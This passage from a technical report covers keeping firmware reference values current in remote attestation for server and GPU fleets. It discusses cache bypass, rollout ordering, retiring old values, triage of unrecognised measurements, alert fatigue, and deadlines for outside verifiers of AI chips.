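The Verifier must limit how often it does this. Otherwise, a compromised machine could keep reporting made-up hashes, each triggering a query to the provider. Providers may reject excessive requests, and in Howard and colleagues' example the client has to wait two minutes before trying again. A limit of one bypass per query every two minutes would add at most two minutes to the wait for a new value.

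Bypassing the cache does not help if the provider lacks the value. An aggregator may answer from its own store, whose data could be hours old, without passing the bypass instruction on to its sources.

It also doesn't help with withdrawn values. If a vendor removes a vulnerable version, machines that run it still match the cached result, so no mismatch prompts a new query. In the example, the Verifier could accept the withdrawn version for up to an hour. Howard and colleagues suggest that the provider could instruct the shared cache to delete its copy after an unexpected revocation. Verifiers would still have their own copies for up to ten minutes.

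For planned updates, an operator can avoid the delay by waiting an hour between publication and the first restart. If the example fleet started its rollout at publication, about 52 servers would restart in the first hour, but with daily challenges, only about one of them would be challenged between its restart and the end of that hour. If the Verifier also challenged every server right after its restart, all 52 could fail.

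### Whether reference values change infrequently

Howard and colleagues assume that changes such as firmware updates are "relatively infrequent", which is fair for a single server model. The example fleet's Verifier carries out 12,500 appraisals a day, or about 4.6 million a year. Vendors issue 17 to 20 releases a year, or one for every 230,000 to 270,000 appraisals, so fetching the values again for each appraisal would be wasteful.

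A large operator has more releases to track. Suppose it has five server models, each with 12 measured components, and different teams or vendors release each component separately four times a year. That makes 5 × 12 × 4 = 240 releases a year, or one every day and a half. With ten-day rollouts, six or seven would be under way at any time. The number would be lower if the models shared components, and higher if the operator rebuilt its own images often.

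Different organisations also set the schedules. NVIDIA's *Appendix F. Deployment Detail Checklist* divides the parts of one deployment among the server maker, NVIDIA, the operator and the supplier of the confidential-computing software. An operator that wants to push every value in advance has to follow all of their releases.

With the one-hour limit and 240 releases, the Verifier would be missing some published value for an average of 120 hours a year, or 1.4% of the time. Each result would still change only four times a year. The assumption therefore justifies caching, but a Verifier for a fleet like this is likely to receive out-of-date results routinely and needs an automatic way to bypass them.

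Sixty separate queries an hour come to 1,440 a day, which is manageable. Combining them into one would save requests, but fewer Verifiers would send exactly the same query, so the shared cache would be less useful. The combined query might also be too long. CoSERV puts the whole query in the web address, and Pardue notes that the HTTP standard recommends supporting addresses of at least 8,000 bytes. If each class took 100 bytes, 60 classes would take up 8,000 characters after encoding, not counting the rest of the address.

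Requests may also rise above the average when a serious flaw leads several vendors to release fixes in the same week and operators want to start installing them within minutes. A provider that knows a release is coming could shorten the lifetime of its results from an hour to five minutes, which would raise the shared cache's requests for each query from 24 a day to 288. It would have to make the change at least an hour before the release, because results already in the caches keep their old expiry time.

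## Rolling out an update and retiring old values

Even when new values reach Verifiers promptly, an operator can cause false failures by doing the steps of a rollout in the wrong order. The safe order is:

1. Publish the new reference value.
2. Confirm that every Verifier holds it.
3. Update a small test group.
4. Widen the rollout while Verifiers accept both the old and the new value.
5. Withdraw the old value.

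Swapping any two of these steps causes trouble:

| Steps swapped | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Publish and confirm | The check finds nothing, and a cache may store the "not found" answer |
| Publish and test | The test servers fail until the new value comes out |
| Publish and widen | The whole fleet runs firmware that no Verifier recognises |
| Publish and withdraw | Verifiers have neither value, so every server fails |
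| Confirm and test | Test servers may fail because of an old cache, which looks like a faulty update |
| Confirm and widen | An untested release reaches the whole fleet, and Verifiers with old caches reject it |
| Confirm and withdraw | Servers on the old version fail, and updated ones may fail too |
| Test and widen | A faulty release or manifest reaches every server before anyone has tried it |
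| Test and withdraw | Servers fail until they install an untested update, and rolling back no longer helps |
| Widen and withdraw | Every server outside the test group fails until it updates |

Operators can easily make the mistake of withdrawing the old value once the new release passes its test, before widening the rollout. In the example fleet, with a test group of 50, the other 12,450 servers would then fail within a day. At 1,250 updates a day, the last of them would not pass again for ten days.

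### Confirming and testing

A manifest can be on the vendor's service but missing from a Verifier's cache, so the operator has to check each Verifier directly, for example by replaying recorded Evidence. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to nvattest, its command-line attestation tool, describes one command that saves a GPU's Evidence to a file and another that verifies the file later. An operator could install the update on one isolated server, save its Evidence, and verify the file on every machine that acts as a Verifier, supplying the original challenge each time. A pass would show that the Verifier can get the manifest, that its signature is valid and that the hashes match.

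According to NVIDIA, the data-centre controller described earlier can export golden values for host firmware from one site and import them at another. Administrators could therefore approve a new BIOS at a test site and load its golden values at the other sites before those sites start updating.

The test group should include every hardware variant. If 2% of the servers have an unusual network card, a random group of 50 servers has a 36% chance of including none of them, and a group of 150 still has a 5% chance. Picking a few servers of each known variant takes less effort and is more reliable. The Verifier should challenge the test servers right after they restart, and the operator should wait for the results before continuing the rollout.

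### Google's per-machine policies

Google's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* (May 2024) describes a system that automates much of this work, though Google warns that its systems may change.

A disaggregated machine has several roots of trust, each of which measures one part of it. One might measure what boots on the main processor, and another what boots on a network card with a processor of its own. Google has no single list of acceptable values for the fleet. Each machine has its own policy, a signed file with an entry for every root of trust:

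- the certificate that validates its signatures, and its unique hardware identity
- the firmware it should be running itself
- the expected measurements for each boot stage it reports
- its name and its physical location in the machine, which automated repair systems use

The policy also has a unique serial number, which Google uses to revoke it. The system works as follows:

1. When staff assemble or repair a machine, Google creates a model of its hardware that lists the expected roots of trust. The control plane, the software that manages the fleet, keeps this model current when parts change.
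2. The control plane also keeps track of which software the machine should run and which root of trust should measure it.
3. It derives a policy from the hardware model and the assigned software, signs it and stores it on the machine.
4. When the intended hardware or software changes, it generates a new policy, and Google revokes the old one.
5. Before the job scheduler gives the machine any work, it fetches the policy from the machine and checks the signature and the revocation list.
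6. It sends a fresh challenge to each root of trust and compares the signed answers with the policy. The BMC, or a similar component, passes the messages along but needs no special trust.
7. If everything matches, the machine receives short-lived credentials that let its jobs use other services.

Google stores policies on the machines because job schedulers have to stay available. A scheduler that had to query a policy database would stop approving machines whenever the database was down. For the same reason, the schedulers keep the public keys and the revocation list locally. The keys arrive with the operating-system image. Google pushes the revocation list through a system that can send urgent updates quickly and that it also uses for other credentials.

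A compromised machine could present its old policy along with its old firmware, and it would pass until the new revocation list reached the scheduler. Changing the signing key also needs care, because policies Google signed with a new key would presumably fail the signature check until the schedulers had the image containing that key.

The main advantage of a per-machine policy over a fleet-wide list is that an old version is acceptable only on machines that are still supposed to run it. Google does not explain how it keeps a machine's policy consistent with its firmware during an update. Since the check happens just before a machine gets work, the control plane could change both while the machine is idle.

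The drawback is that one release for the whole example fleet would require 12,500 new policies and 12,500 revocations. At 17 to 20 releases a year, the revocation list would grow by 212,500 to 250,000 entries, or about 2 MB if each took eight bytes.

### Halting a rollout automatically

A machine that fails attestation in Google's system gets no customer jobs. The repair system receives an alert and automatically tries to reinstall the machine's software. If failures rise during a rollout, the system stops the rollout and alerts engineers, because Google has found that faulty rollouts cause most failures. If reinstalling doesn't fix the machines, Google rolls back the update or releases corrected software.

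Google does not publish its threshold for stopping a rollout. Suppose the example fleet stops after 20 updated servers have failed, and a missing reference value makes every updated server fail. If the Verifier challenges each server as soon as it restarts, the rollout stops after about 23 minutes. With only the normal daily challenges, it stops after about 4.3 hours, when about 220 servers have updated.

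The rule for halting a rollout should count failures on updated servers separately from failures on servers that have not updated. If the operator withdraws the old reference value too early, the servers that have not updated will fail, and halting the rollout would leave them on a version that the Verifier rejects. Reinstalling the software doesn't fix a missing reference value, because the same software produces the same measurement.

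### How long to accept both versions

The overlap has to last at least as long as the rollout. It should also leave time to notice a problem and roll back, since servers that return to the old version need its reference value again. If the operator watches the fleet for a week after a ten-day rollout and would need another ten days to reverse it, the minimum is

10 + 7 + 10 = 27 days

Some servers will miss the rollout because they are offline or under repair. Suppose this is true of 2% of the example fleet, or 250 servers, and that half of the remaining ones return and update in each week after the rollout ends:

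| Day on which the operator withdraws the old value | Servers still on the old version |
|---|---|
| 10 | 250 |
| 17 | 125 |
| 24 | 63 |
| 31 | 31 |
| 38 | 16 |
| 66 | 1 |

Each extra week of overlap prevents half as many false failures as the week before, but adds the same security risk. During the overlap, if an attacker reinstalls the old firmware on a server, perhaps to exploit a flaw that the update fixed, the server will still pass attestation. This applies to all 12,500 servers, including those already updated.

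Day 31 is a reasonable compromise. It covers the 27 days and leaves 31 late servers, which the operator can update on an isolated network before they go back into service. Waiting for nearly all of them to update would take another five weeks.

The Verifier can reduce the exposure by recording which servers have updated and rejecting the old version from them. If it accepts both versions from every server during a 31-day overlap, the old version is acceptable for 12,500 × 31 = 387,500 server-days. If it stops accepting the old version from each server as soon as that server updates, the total falls to about 66,000. But the operator has to reset these records before a rollback, or every server that returns to the old version will fail verification.

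A serious flaw in the old version justifies a shorter overlap. The operator could finish the rollout in two days and withdraw the old value immediately, accepting that servers that missed the update will fail attestation when they return. At 80 minutes per update, the two-day rollout would keep about 350 servers out of use at any time, compared with 70 in the ten-day rollout.

### Limits on rollback and intermediate versions

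The 27-day calculation assumes that servers can return to their earlier firmware. NVIDIA's guide for the DGX H100 and H200 includes a procedure for forcing a firmware downgrade, but NVIDIA prohibits some downgrades, such as taking Hopper boards back below 1.8.0, as described earlier. According to NVIDIA, the July 2026 bundle contains version 1.9.0 of the GPU tray package, so a server that installs it from 1.7.1 apparently has no supported way to return to 1.7.1.

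For an update that crosses this line, the old value only has to stay for servers that have not yet updated. But if the release is bad, the operator has lost its easiest remedy and must wait for a fix or move to another version above the line. A longer test is therefore worthwhile.

The July 2026 bundles also limit rollback. Retimers are chips that clean up signals on fast connections. NVIDIA's *Known Issues* for the DGX B200 warns that, after an update to bundle 26.07.1, rolling the retimers back to an earlier bundle fails, even though their firmware has the same version number in each bundle. NVIDIA's *Known Issues* for bundle 26.07.2 describes the same problem. A server that rolls back could therefore have new retimer firmware alongside older versions of everything else. If the Verifier checks the retimers and the old and new retimer builds have different hashes, it will need to accept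 this combination.

Operators of the DGX B200 also cannot update the firmware of GPU tray components individually. They have to install the whole tray package, so rolling back one component's bad firmware also restores the old versions of the others, and the Verifier needs reference values for all of those old versions.

Servers that have missed several updates may have to pass through an intermediate version. Supermicro tells customers with H100 firmware older than 1.1.2 to install 1.1.2 and the matching retimer firmware before anything newer. NVIDIA's *Version 25.12.1* for the DGX B200 lists a "transition package" for the GPU tray alongside the latest package. A server that attests between the two updates may report a value that matches neither the old one nor the new one. The operator can keep the intermediate value on the list, or keep the server out of service until it has installed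 both updates.

### Four ways to retire a value

A reference value can have an expiry date. The Verifier needs no message on that day to stop accepting the value, so this works even if the connection to the provider is down. However, somebody has to choose the date before knowing how the rollout will go.

Suppose the old manifest in the example fleet expires on day 31. On day 5, with half the servers updated, the operator finds a fault and pauses the rollout. The vendor needs four weeks to fix the fault. When the old manifest expires, the 6,250 servers still on the old version start to fail attestation, at about 260 an hour, although nothing on them has changed. If the operator had rolled back the other half, all 12,500 would fail. The provider should renew the manifest for as long as any server needs it, and use a different method to withdraw the old value when the rollout is finished.

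Certificates that sign manifests expire too. NVIDIA's attestation results include their expiry dates, so an operator can set an alert for a month beforehand. Version 3.0 of the result format also reports whether a certificate is valid, expired, invalid or revoked, while version 2.0 combines these checks into one true-or-false answer. NVIDIA's *Attestation SDK APIs* says the company's Python toolkit, now deprecated, uses version 2.0 by default. NVIDIA's cloud Verifier also has separate error codes for expired and revoked certificates.

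The vendor can also revoke the certificate that signed the manifest. NVIDIA tells users that a revoked driver or VBIOS is no longer usable and that they must switch to an unrevoked version. Revocation is the right response to a dangerous release, but it affects every customer at once, whatever stage their rollouts have reached. If one certificate signed several manifests, revoking it would retire them all.

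Verifiers look up a certificate's status with the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). NVIDIA's *API Documentation* describes the company's OCSP service as real-time, but NVIDIA's *OCSP Client* lets a Verifier store the answers for as long as its operator chooses. If the Verifier stored them for 24 hours and challenged each server once a day, a server could run a revoked version for almost two days before failing a check. Adding a fresh random number to each request prevents the reuse of old answers. The Python toolkit does this by default when it checks GPUs locally, but every check then depends on the OCSP service being available.

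Raising a minimum version retires every older release in one step, including any the operator has forgotten. This works only if the vendor raised the version number, and raising the minimum too early has the same effect as withdrawing a hash too early. NVIDIA's rollback limit does not replace such a minimum, because it does not make late servers update, and "not supported" does not necessarily mean that the hardware prevents a downgrade.

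Finally, the provider can issue a new list of active values that omits the old one. As the CoRIM example showed, the old value remains acceptable until any earlier lists that contain it have expired or the provider has revoked them. An operator that maintains its own list can remove a value when its own rollout finishes, without affecting other customers.

For routine updates, the operator's own list is usually the best choice, because the operator knows which servers have not been updated yet. A security fix also calls for a higher minimum version. Vendors should reserve revocation for releases that nobody should run, and set expiry dates late enough to serve as a backstop.

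### Pre-release drivers

NVIDIA also uses revocation to mark the manifests for drivers that it gives some customers before general release. It places the certificates for these manifests on hold. In the general certificate standard, a hold is a temporary revocation that the issuer can lift.

NVIDIA's cloud Verifier used to pass GPUs whose manifests had this status. Since version 3.3, dated 5 December 2024, NVIDIA has required clients to opt in by adding a header to each request. A server with a pre-release driver could therefore have passed on 4 December and failed the next day with the same driver, manifest and certificate. An operator who checked only for changes in measurements would not have found the cause.

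The change still appears to be in force, as the service's later release notes, up to August 2025, do not reverse it. NVIDIA's local tools also reject held certificates by default, though the GPU verifier, the Python toolkit and the newer nvattest each have an option to accept them.

An operator testing a pre-release driver should turn the option on only for the test group. With the cloud service, whoever sends the request decides whether to opt in. If the server being checked sends it, a Relying Party that looks only at the overall result might unknowingly accept a pre-release driver. The result contains a warning when a certificate is on hold, and a production policy should reject any result with that warning. When the test ends, the operator should move the test servers to a released driver before turning the option off, or the servers will fail.

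## Telling an out-of-date reference value from tampering

An unrecognised measurement can mean that an attacker has altered the machine. It can also mean that nobody has published the new value, that the value has not reached the Verifier or has expired, that somebody legitimately changed the hardware, or that the software has a fault. The operator can't tell which from the hash alone and has to look at the manifest lookup, the machine's earlier measurements and the pattern of failures across the fleet.

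### Signs of each cause

| Cause | Distinguishing sign | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Value never published | The provider's current list has no entry for the version | Ask the vendor whether it supports the version |
| Value not arrived | The provider's list has the entry, but the Verifier has no copy | Fetch again, bypassing caches |
| Value expired | The machine reports the same measurements as when it last passed | Read the expiry dates of the manifest and its certificate |
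| Legitimate hardware change | One device differs from others with the same versions, starting after a repair or part swap | Find the repair in the service record |
| Faulty software | The Verifier has a valid manifest, but many machines with one release fail in the same way | Compare the installed files with the vendor's release |
| Altered machine | The value matches no release, and none of the other causes explains it | Isolate the machine and investigate |

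For GPUs, error codes identify the cause in some of these cases. NVIDIA's cloud Verifier returns code 5009 if the manifest service doesn't have the requested file, 5008 if the download fails, 4011 for an expired certificate and 5002 for a revoked one. The rest of the result is empty in these cases, so the operator has to log the code. A failed lookup doesn't rule out tampering, because the Verifier has not compared any measurements.

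Code 5009 could come from an old "not found" response in a cache, so the operator should check a fresh copy of the service's list of manifests. If the manifest isn't listed, NVIDIA's compatibility matrix shows whether the company supports that combination of GPU, VBIOS and driver.

The quickest test for an expired value is to compare the failing measurements with the last ones that passed. If they are identical, the change was in the Verifier's list, its policy or a certificate.

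Software faults are harder to distinguish from attacks. A thousand servers that fail identically probably have a common cause, but an attacker who controls the update system could produce the same pattern. The operator should check the installed files against the vendor's signed release before blaming a bug.

Cloud customers have more difficulty telling an update from tampering because they cannot see the operator's maintenance records. Google's *Confidential VM attestation* warns that firmware updates to AMD's security processor can happen at any time, so a customer could see a new firmware version in its Evidence without having changed anything. Google's *Verify a Confidential VM instance's firmware* explains that the company keeps the measurement registers consistent for the virtual machine's own firmware, which helps prevent updates from blocking customers' workloads.

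### Documented failures

Some Hopper GPUs develop memory faults. NVIDIA can permanently turn off a faulty memory channel by programming fuses (one-time switches in the chip), so the customer doesn't have to return the GPU. The repaired GPU works normally, but its hardware measurements change. Driver versions 550.54.14, 550.54.15, 550.90.07, 550.90.12 and 550.113 do not recognise the change as legitimate, so the GPU can fail attestation. Version 550.127.05 fixed this.

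To a Verifier, this looks a lot like tampering because the manifest is valid, only one device fails, and its measurements differ from the last ones that passed. NVIDIA tells customers to upgrade the driver and, if a GPU fails before then, to refer their security teams to its advisory. But the advisory does not list which measurements the repair changes, so an affected driver and a mismatch don't prove that a repair is the cause. The operator should also look for the repair in the GPU's service record and confirm that the GPU passes with the newer driver. The operator should save the Evidence before upgrading, because the upgrade would also replace a driver that an attacker had altered.

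The H200 case involved a missing manifest. In March 2025 a prospective buyer asked on NVIDIA's forum, in *H200 Confidential Compute Fully Supported?*, whether anybody had attestation working on that GPU. The post linked to a bug report about a VBIOS, 96009D0002, that had no manifest in NVIDIA's service. The buyer couldn't find one either, but did find a manifest for what seemed to be a newer version, 9600BC0002. Nobody replied to the post.

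NVIDIA generates manifests as part of its driver and VBIOS builds, so it is more likely that the company had not uploaded the file, either by mistake or because it did not support that version. Either way, owners of H200s with that VBIOS could not use the service to check whether it was genuine. Switching to a VBIOS with a manifest would let the GPU pass attestation, but it would not show whether the old firmware had been tampered with.

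*Recurring firmware measurement mismatch at index 9 after VM reboot*, by GitHub user lripoll96, describes H100s attached to confidential virtual machines in Google's cloud. A GPU that had been working normally failed after its virtual machine rebooted, whether the user or Google triggered the reboot. The firmware measurement in slot 9 did not match its reference value, and only a full stop and start of the virtual machine cleared the error.

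An out-of-date reference value is an unlikely cause, because stopping a virtual machine does not change the Verifier's list. The reboot may have left the GPU in a state that a full stop clears. But a cloud customer may get a different GPU after a stop and start, and then the new pass is not evidence about the old one. NVIDIA's attestation results include a device identifier, so the customer can check whether the GPU changed. Finding out what slot 9 measures is harder, because the entries in NVIDIA's GPU manifests have generic names.

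After a mismatch, NVIDIA generally advises operators to reset the device, reload the driver and try again, and to stop using the device if it still fails. This suits a temporary fault, but after a memory repair it would lead the operator to stop using a working GPU that NVIDIA had repaired to avoid a return.

Google's finding that bugs in software rollouts cause most attestation failures comes from a much larger fleet, but Google gives no percentages. The mix of causes might also differ for an outside Verifier, because Google writes its own policies, while an outside Verifier often has to wait for another company's reference values.

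### The chance that a flagged server is the altered one

Suppose a new reference value reaches the Verifier two days after a rollout starts, by which time 1,875 uncompromised servers in the example fleet have failed their daily challenges. An attacker has altered one more server, which has also failed. If an analyst picks a flagged server at random, the chance that it is the altered one is

1 / (1,875 + 1) = 0.053%

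or about 0.05%. The Verifier compared every hash correctly. Its list was out of date, and honest servers with the new release far outnumber altered ones.

Other attack detectors have the same problem. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites Stefan Axelsson's argument that even a highly accurate detector produces too many false alarms when real attacks are rare.

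| Uncompromised servers flagged | Chance that a flagged server is the altered one |
|---|---|
| 1,875 | 0.05% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 0 | 100% |

At 30 minutes per server, checking all 1,876 by hand would take about 940 hours. Grouping them by measurement first is much faster. The uncompromised servers run the same release, so most will report the same new hash, or one of a few if the hardware varies. An altered component cannot have the same hash as the genuine one.

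Suppose 1,871 of the uncompromised servers fall into three large groups, and the other four have unusual values because of repairs or settings. With the altered server, there are five outliers, each with a 20% chance of being the altered one. An analyst can check all five in two and a half hours.

Sorting servers into groups works only if the Verifier has separate measurements for each component. A combined hash that includes something unique to each machine would put every server in its own group. An attacker who altered hundreds of servers in the same way would also create a large group, which could be mistaken for a hardware variant. The Verifier therefore has to treat large groups as unrecognised until a trusted source supplies their values.

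### Re-checking stored Evidence

When the late manifest arrives, the operator can compare it with the Evidence that the flagged servers have already sent, provided that somebody kept it. Keylime normally overwrites this data after reaching a verdict. Red Hat's *Keylime’s durable attestation makes security auditable* (2023) describes an experimental option that keeps it, so that the check can be repeated later:

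1. Confirm which TPM the signing key belongs to, using a record from when the machine registered.
2. Check the TPM's signature on the Evidence. Look for a repeated challenge or a timer value out of sequence, either of which would reveal that somebody had replaced a record with a copy of an older one.
3. Check the logs against the signed registers.
4. Check the signatures on the reference values and policy, then compare them with the Evidence.

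The system that stores the Evidence doesn't have to be trustworthy, because any change to a record would either invalidate the TPM's signature or cause a mismatch with the signed registers. However, the link between the key and the TPM needs protection, and so do the old policies. Red Hat proposes recording the policies' signatures in a tamper-resistant log.

Red Hat designed this mainly for audits, where checking old Evidence against the policy in force at the time should reproduce the original verdict. Red Hat also suggests applying a different policy to old Evidence, for example to find out when a machine was first exposed to a newly discovered flaw. Old Evidence can be re-checked against a manifest that arrived late in the same way.

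In the example, 1,875 servers match the new manifest and one does not. The stored Evidence could be two days old, so the operator should send all of them a fresh challenge before they return to sensitive work. The fresh challenge can't replace the re-check, because an attacker might have restored the genuine firmware in the meantime. The altered server would then pass the challenge, but its stored Evidence would still fail the re-check.

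A successful re-check leaves several possibilities open:

- The attacker altered something that the machine does not measure, or altered it after the machine sent the Evidence.
- The vendor's release is itself malicious. Its manifest would match the malicious build.
- The release is genuine but has a known flaw. Only a minimum version or a revocation would catch this.

Some uncompromised servers will also fail the re-check, such as those with a repaired memory channel or an unusual card that the new reference values do not cover.

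Keeping Evidence takes little storage. If each server's Evidence is 1 MB, daily challenges for the example fleet produce 12.5 GB a day, or about 4.6 TB a year. But Evidence can reveal a lot about a customer's machines, so access to it needs to be restricted.

### Separating "unrecognised" from "known bad"

A measurement is known bad if somebody has specific information against it, for example that the vendor has revoked that release or that the hash belongs to known malicious software. A measurement is unrecognised if the Verifier has no information for or against it. A server with either kind of measurement should not receive confidential data. Staff should act on a known-bad server immediately, but they can leave an unrecognised one for a limited time while the operator looks for the missing value.

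The IETF has a draft vocabulary for attestation results. Voit, Birkholz and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions*, sort results into four tiers: none, affirming, warning and contraindicated (meaning explicitly untrustworthy). Software and firmware get different treatment:

| Finding | Code | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| Unrecognised software in memory | 33 | Warning |
| Known-bad software in memory | 96 | Contraindicated |
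| Recognised but untrustworthy hardware or firmware | 96 | Contraindicated |
| Unrecognised hardware or firmware that the Verifier should recognise | 97 | Contraindicated |

A Relying Party that reads only the tier could therefore treat a late value for GPU firmware as if the firmware were known bad, so it needs to read the exact code too. The draft also has a general code, 1, in the "none" tier, for Evidence with unknown elements that the Verifier cannot evaluate. A Verifier could plausibly use code 1 while a manifest is missing, and use 97 only after confirming that it has every current manifest. The draft vocabulary could still change, so vendors and Verifiers that use it should agree on how to apply these codes.

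A triage procedure could run as follows:

1. Stop giving the server sensitive work. Save its Evidence before anyone restarts it or reinstalls its software.
2. Check the signature, the challenge and the device's certificate. If any of these fails, the measurements are unreliable and the server needs a separate investigation.
3. Compare the measurements with revoked releases, minimum versions and any list of known malicious builds. Treat a match as known bad.
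4. Check whether the Verifier has a current manifest for every component. If not, query the provider directly and appraise the server again.
5. Group the remaining servers by component and measurement, and compare the groups with the rollout records.
6. Investigate the outliers first. Look for repairs, part swaps and debugging modes, which NVIDIA lists as a possible cause of GPU mismatches.
7. When a missing value arrives, re-check the stored Evidence and send a fresh challenge.
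8. Escalate any server that is still unexplained after a fixed time, such as 24 hours.

The deadline keeps staff from using "waiting for a manifest" as an excuse indefinitely. Automatic repair can continue for servers whose fault has been explained. If the fault is unexplained, staff should copy the server's disk before reinstalling the software, because reinstalling could destroy evidence on it.

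The procedure depends on having these records:

| Record | Why the operator needs it |
|---|---|
| Signed Evidence, logs, challenge and device certificates | To repeat the appraisal |
| Last Evidence that passed | To see whether the machine or the list changed |
| Manifests and policy in use, with expiry times and the last check with the provider | To find missing, expired or outdated values |
| Error codes and every field of the attestation result | To distinguish a failed lookup from a mismatch |
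| Update, restart, repair and part-swap times | To explain legitimate changes |
| Decisions and exceptions, with their reasons and end dates | To review them later |

Operators need to keep the original Evidence along with the attestation result. Version 1.0 of NVIDIA's result format can list the slots that did not match, with the expected and actual values, but versions 2.0 and 3.0 show only whether the comparison succeeded. Operators using those later versions need the Evidence to work out what differed.

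### How staff respond to repeated false alarms

Security teams already receive far more alerts than they can examine closely. Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts from a supercomputing centre in Illinois in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*. The centre's nine-person security team faced 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, and about 0.01% were associated with successful attacks. Another 49% were "benign triggers", where the tool correctly detected something that had a legitimate explanation. An unrecognised measurement after a legitimate update is much like a benign trigger. The data come from one site with an unusually open network, so the proportions may not apply elsewhere.

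Yang and colleagues also mention the data breach at the retailer Target, where security tools raised alerts before the attack and staff did not act on them. The breach shows that staff can miss real alerts, but it doesn't show that earlier false alarms were the reason.

Experimental results are mixed. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), volunteers recruited at a North Carolina university judged 50 simulated alarms about suspicious logins. The share of false alarms was 50% for one group and 86% for the other. The analysis covered 51 people.

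| Median result | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real alarms escalated | 83% | 86% |
| Share of escalated alarms that were real | 80% | 33% |
| Time to finish | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The group with more false alarms worked more slowly and escalated more of them, but it was not significantly worse at catching the real ones. However, it saw only seven real alarms. The sessions also lasted about an hour, so the experiment could not show what happens after months of false alarms.

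People seem to miss more threats when threats are very rare. In an earlier experiment with simulated email, attacks were significantly more likely to succeed when they made up 1% of messages than when they were more common. In the Sandia National Laboratories slides *Characterizing Human Performance* (2021), Speed, Wheeler and colleagues cite visual-search research in which people found fewer than 27% of targets that appeared 0.078% of the time. They also warn that many false alarms can bias analysts toward "no threat", and they include treaty verification inspectors among those at risk. Their own simulation of a guarded site had only 12 participants and was too easy to settle the question.

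The 0.05% rate in the example is even lower than 0.078%, although looking for a shape on a screen is different from investigating a server. The experiments support only the conclusion that false alarms waste time even at moderate rates, and that people probably miss more real attacks when attacks are as rare as in the example.

The controlled experiment's review of earlier research suggests another reason to sort alarms before staff see them. People who cannot check whether an alarm is correct tend to act on all alarms or ignore all of them. An analyst who sees only "measurement does not match" is in that position. Adding the lookup result, the last passing measurement and the number of servers with the same value gives the analyst something to check.

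Staff can also silence false alarms by adding exclusions, which then tend to stay. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) studied nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules for detecting attacks. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years. Exclusions lasted about as long on rules that were the collection's only ones for an attack technique, so maintainers did not seem to review the riskiest exclusions sooner.

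An attacker without special privileges could exploit 64.1% of the exclusions based on a file path just by choosing a suitable file name. Keylime's excluded file names carry a similar risk.

These are public detection rules, and attestation policies may have a different history. But staff face similar pressure, particularly if late reference values cause many failures at every release. An exception for an unrecognised measurement should cover one exact hash on named servers and expire within days. If the vendor's manifest still hasn't arrived by then, somebody has to decide again whether to accept the risk.

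## How soon an outside AI-chip verifier must learn new values

An operator that finds an unrecognised measurement on one of its servers can check its rollout records. A regulator, a treaty body or an independent auditor usually can't, because somebody else runs the servers. These verifiers learn about a firmware update only if the vendor or the operator tells them.

False alarms are also more serious for an outside Verifier. An operator that wrongly flags a server loses the use of it for a while, but a treaty body that wrongly flags one because its list of hashes is out of date may be accusing a state of cheating. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists possible responses to an ambiguous finding, from a request for clarification to focused investigations, temporary pauses of AI clusters and partial penalties.

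### What published proposals say about updates

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 describe how outsiders could check AI chips. They discuss who may approve firmware and how to stop chips from going back to old versions, but none sets a deadline for the Verifier to receive a new reference value.

Baker and colleagues say the most about reference values. They consider agreements between rival states, where the Verifier may not trust the company that designed the chips or the values it publishes. One option they suggest is for the Verifier and the Prover (the party under inspection) to create the values together by emulating a compliant boot on hardware that keeps the Prover's code private. They do not discuss how soon after an update this has to happen.

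Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, use a separate processor in a tamper-evident enclosure to monitor an AI chip and check that its owner follows agreed rules. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, would have the processor accept new firmware only if *k* of *n* named parties had signed it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds an expiry date to each update, for example after three months. When the update expires, the chip locks down unless its owner has installed a newer one or the approvers have extended the current one.

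Those three months are a deadline for the chip's owner to install firmware. The approvers would already know the firmware's hash, since they had to sign the file. But this applies only to the flexHEG device's own firmware. The Verifier would still need values for any host firmware, drivers and other parts of the server it wanted to check.

The other proposals have less to say about updates:

- Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose locating exported chips by timing their signed replies to servers at known places. Chip makers would first have to issue a firmware update, which would presumably change the measurements of every chip that installed it. The implementation steps do not include supplying the new values to anyone.
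- *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes using attestation to limit chips to approved functions, with protection against rollback.
- O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, recommend reviewing regulations at least once a year, which is much slower than firmware changes.
- Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, compares 20 mechanisms and finds that attestation able to withstand a hostile government still needs research and development.

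Ansari's finding may explain the gap. Researchers are still working out whether an outsider can trust a chip's report at all, and keeping the list current is a later problem.

However, Petrie and Aarne include keeping false positives rare among their design goals. If "rare" means fewer than one honest server flagged per rollout, we can calculate how soon the verifier must learn new values.

### Deriving the deadline

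Suppose an operator updates servers at a steady rate of *r* a day. The Verifier receives the new reference value *L* days after the first server restarts, and we call *L* the reference lag. The Verifier challenges each server once every *T* days, at a time chosen at random for each server. Assume for now that the lag is no longer than the rollout.

A server that restarts *x* days before the value arrives fails only if a challenge falls within those *x* days. The chance of this is *x*/*T*, or 1 if *x* is greater than *T*. Adding up the chances for all the servers that restart before the value arrives gives

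expected false flags = r × ∫₀ᴸ min(x/T, 1) dx

which works out as

- rL²/(2T) if L is shorter than T
- r(L − T/2) if L is at least T

When the lag *L* is shorter than the interval between challenges, halving it halves both the number of servers at risk and the average chance that each one fails, so false flags fall by three quarters. Once *L* exceeds that interval, each further day of lag adds *r* false flags.

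In the example fleet, *r* is 1,250 and *T* is 1:

| Reference lag | Calculation | Expected false flags |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 1,250 × (2 − 0.5) | 1,875 |
| 1 day | 1,250 × (1 − 0.5) | 625 |
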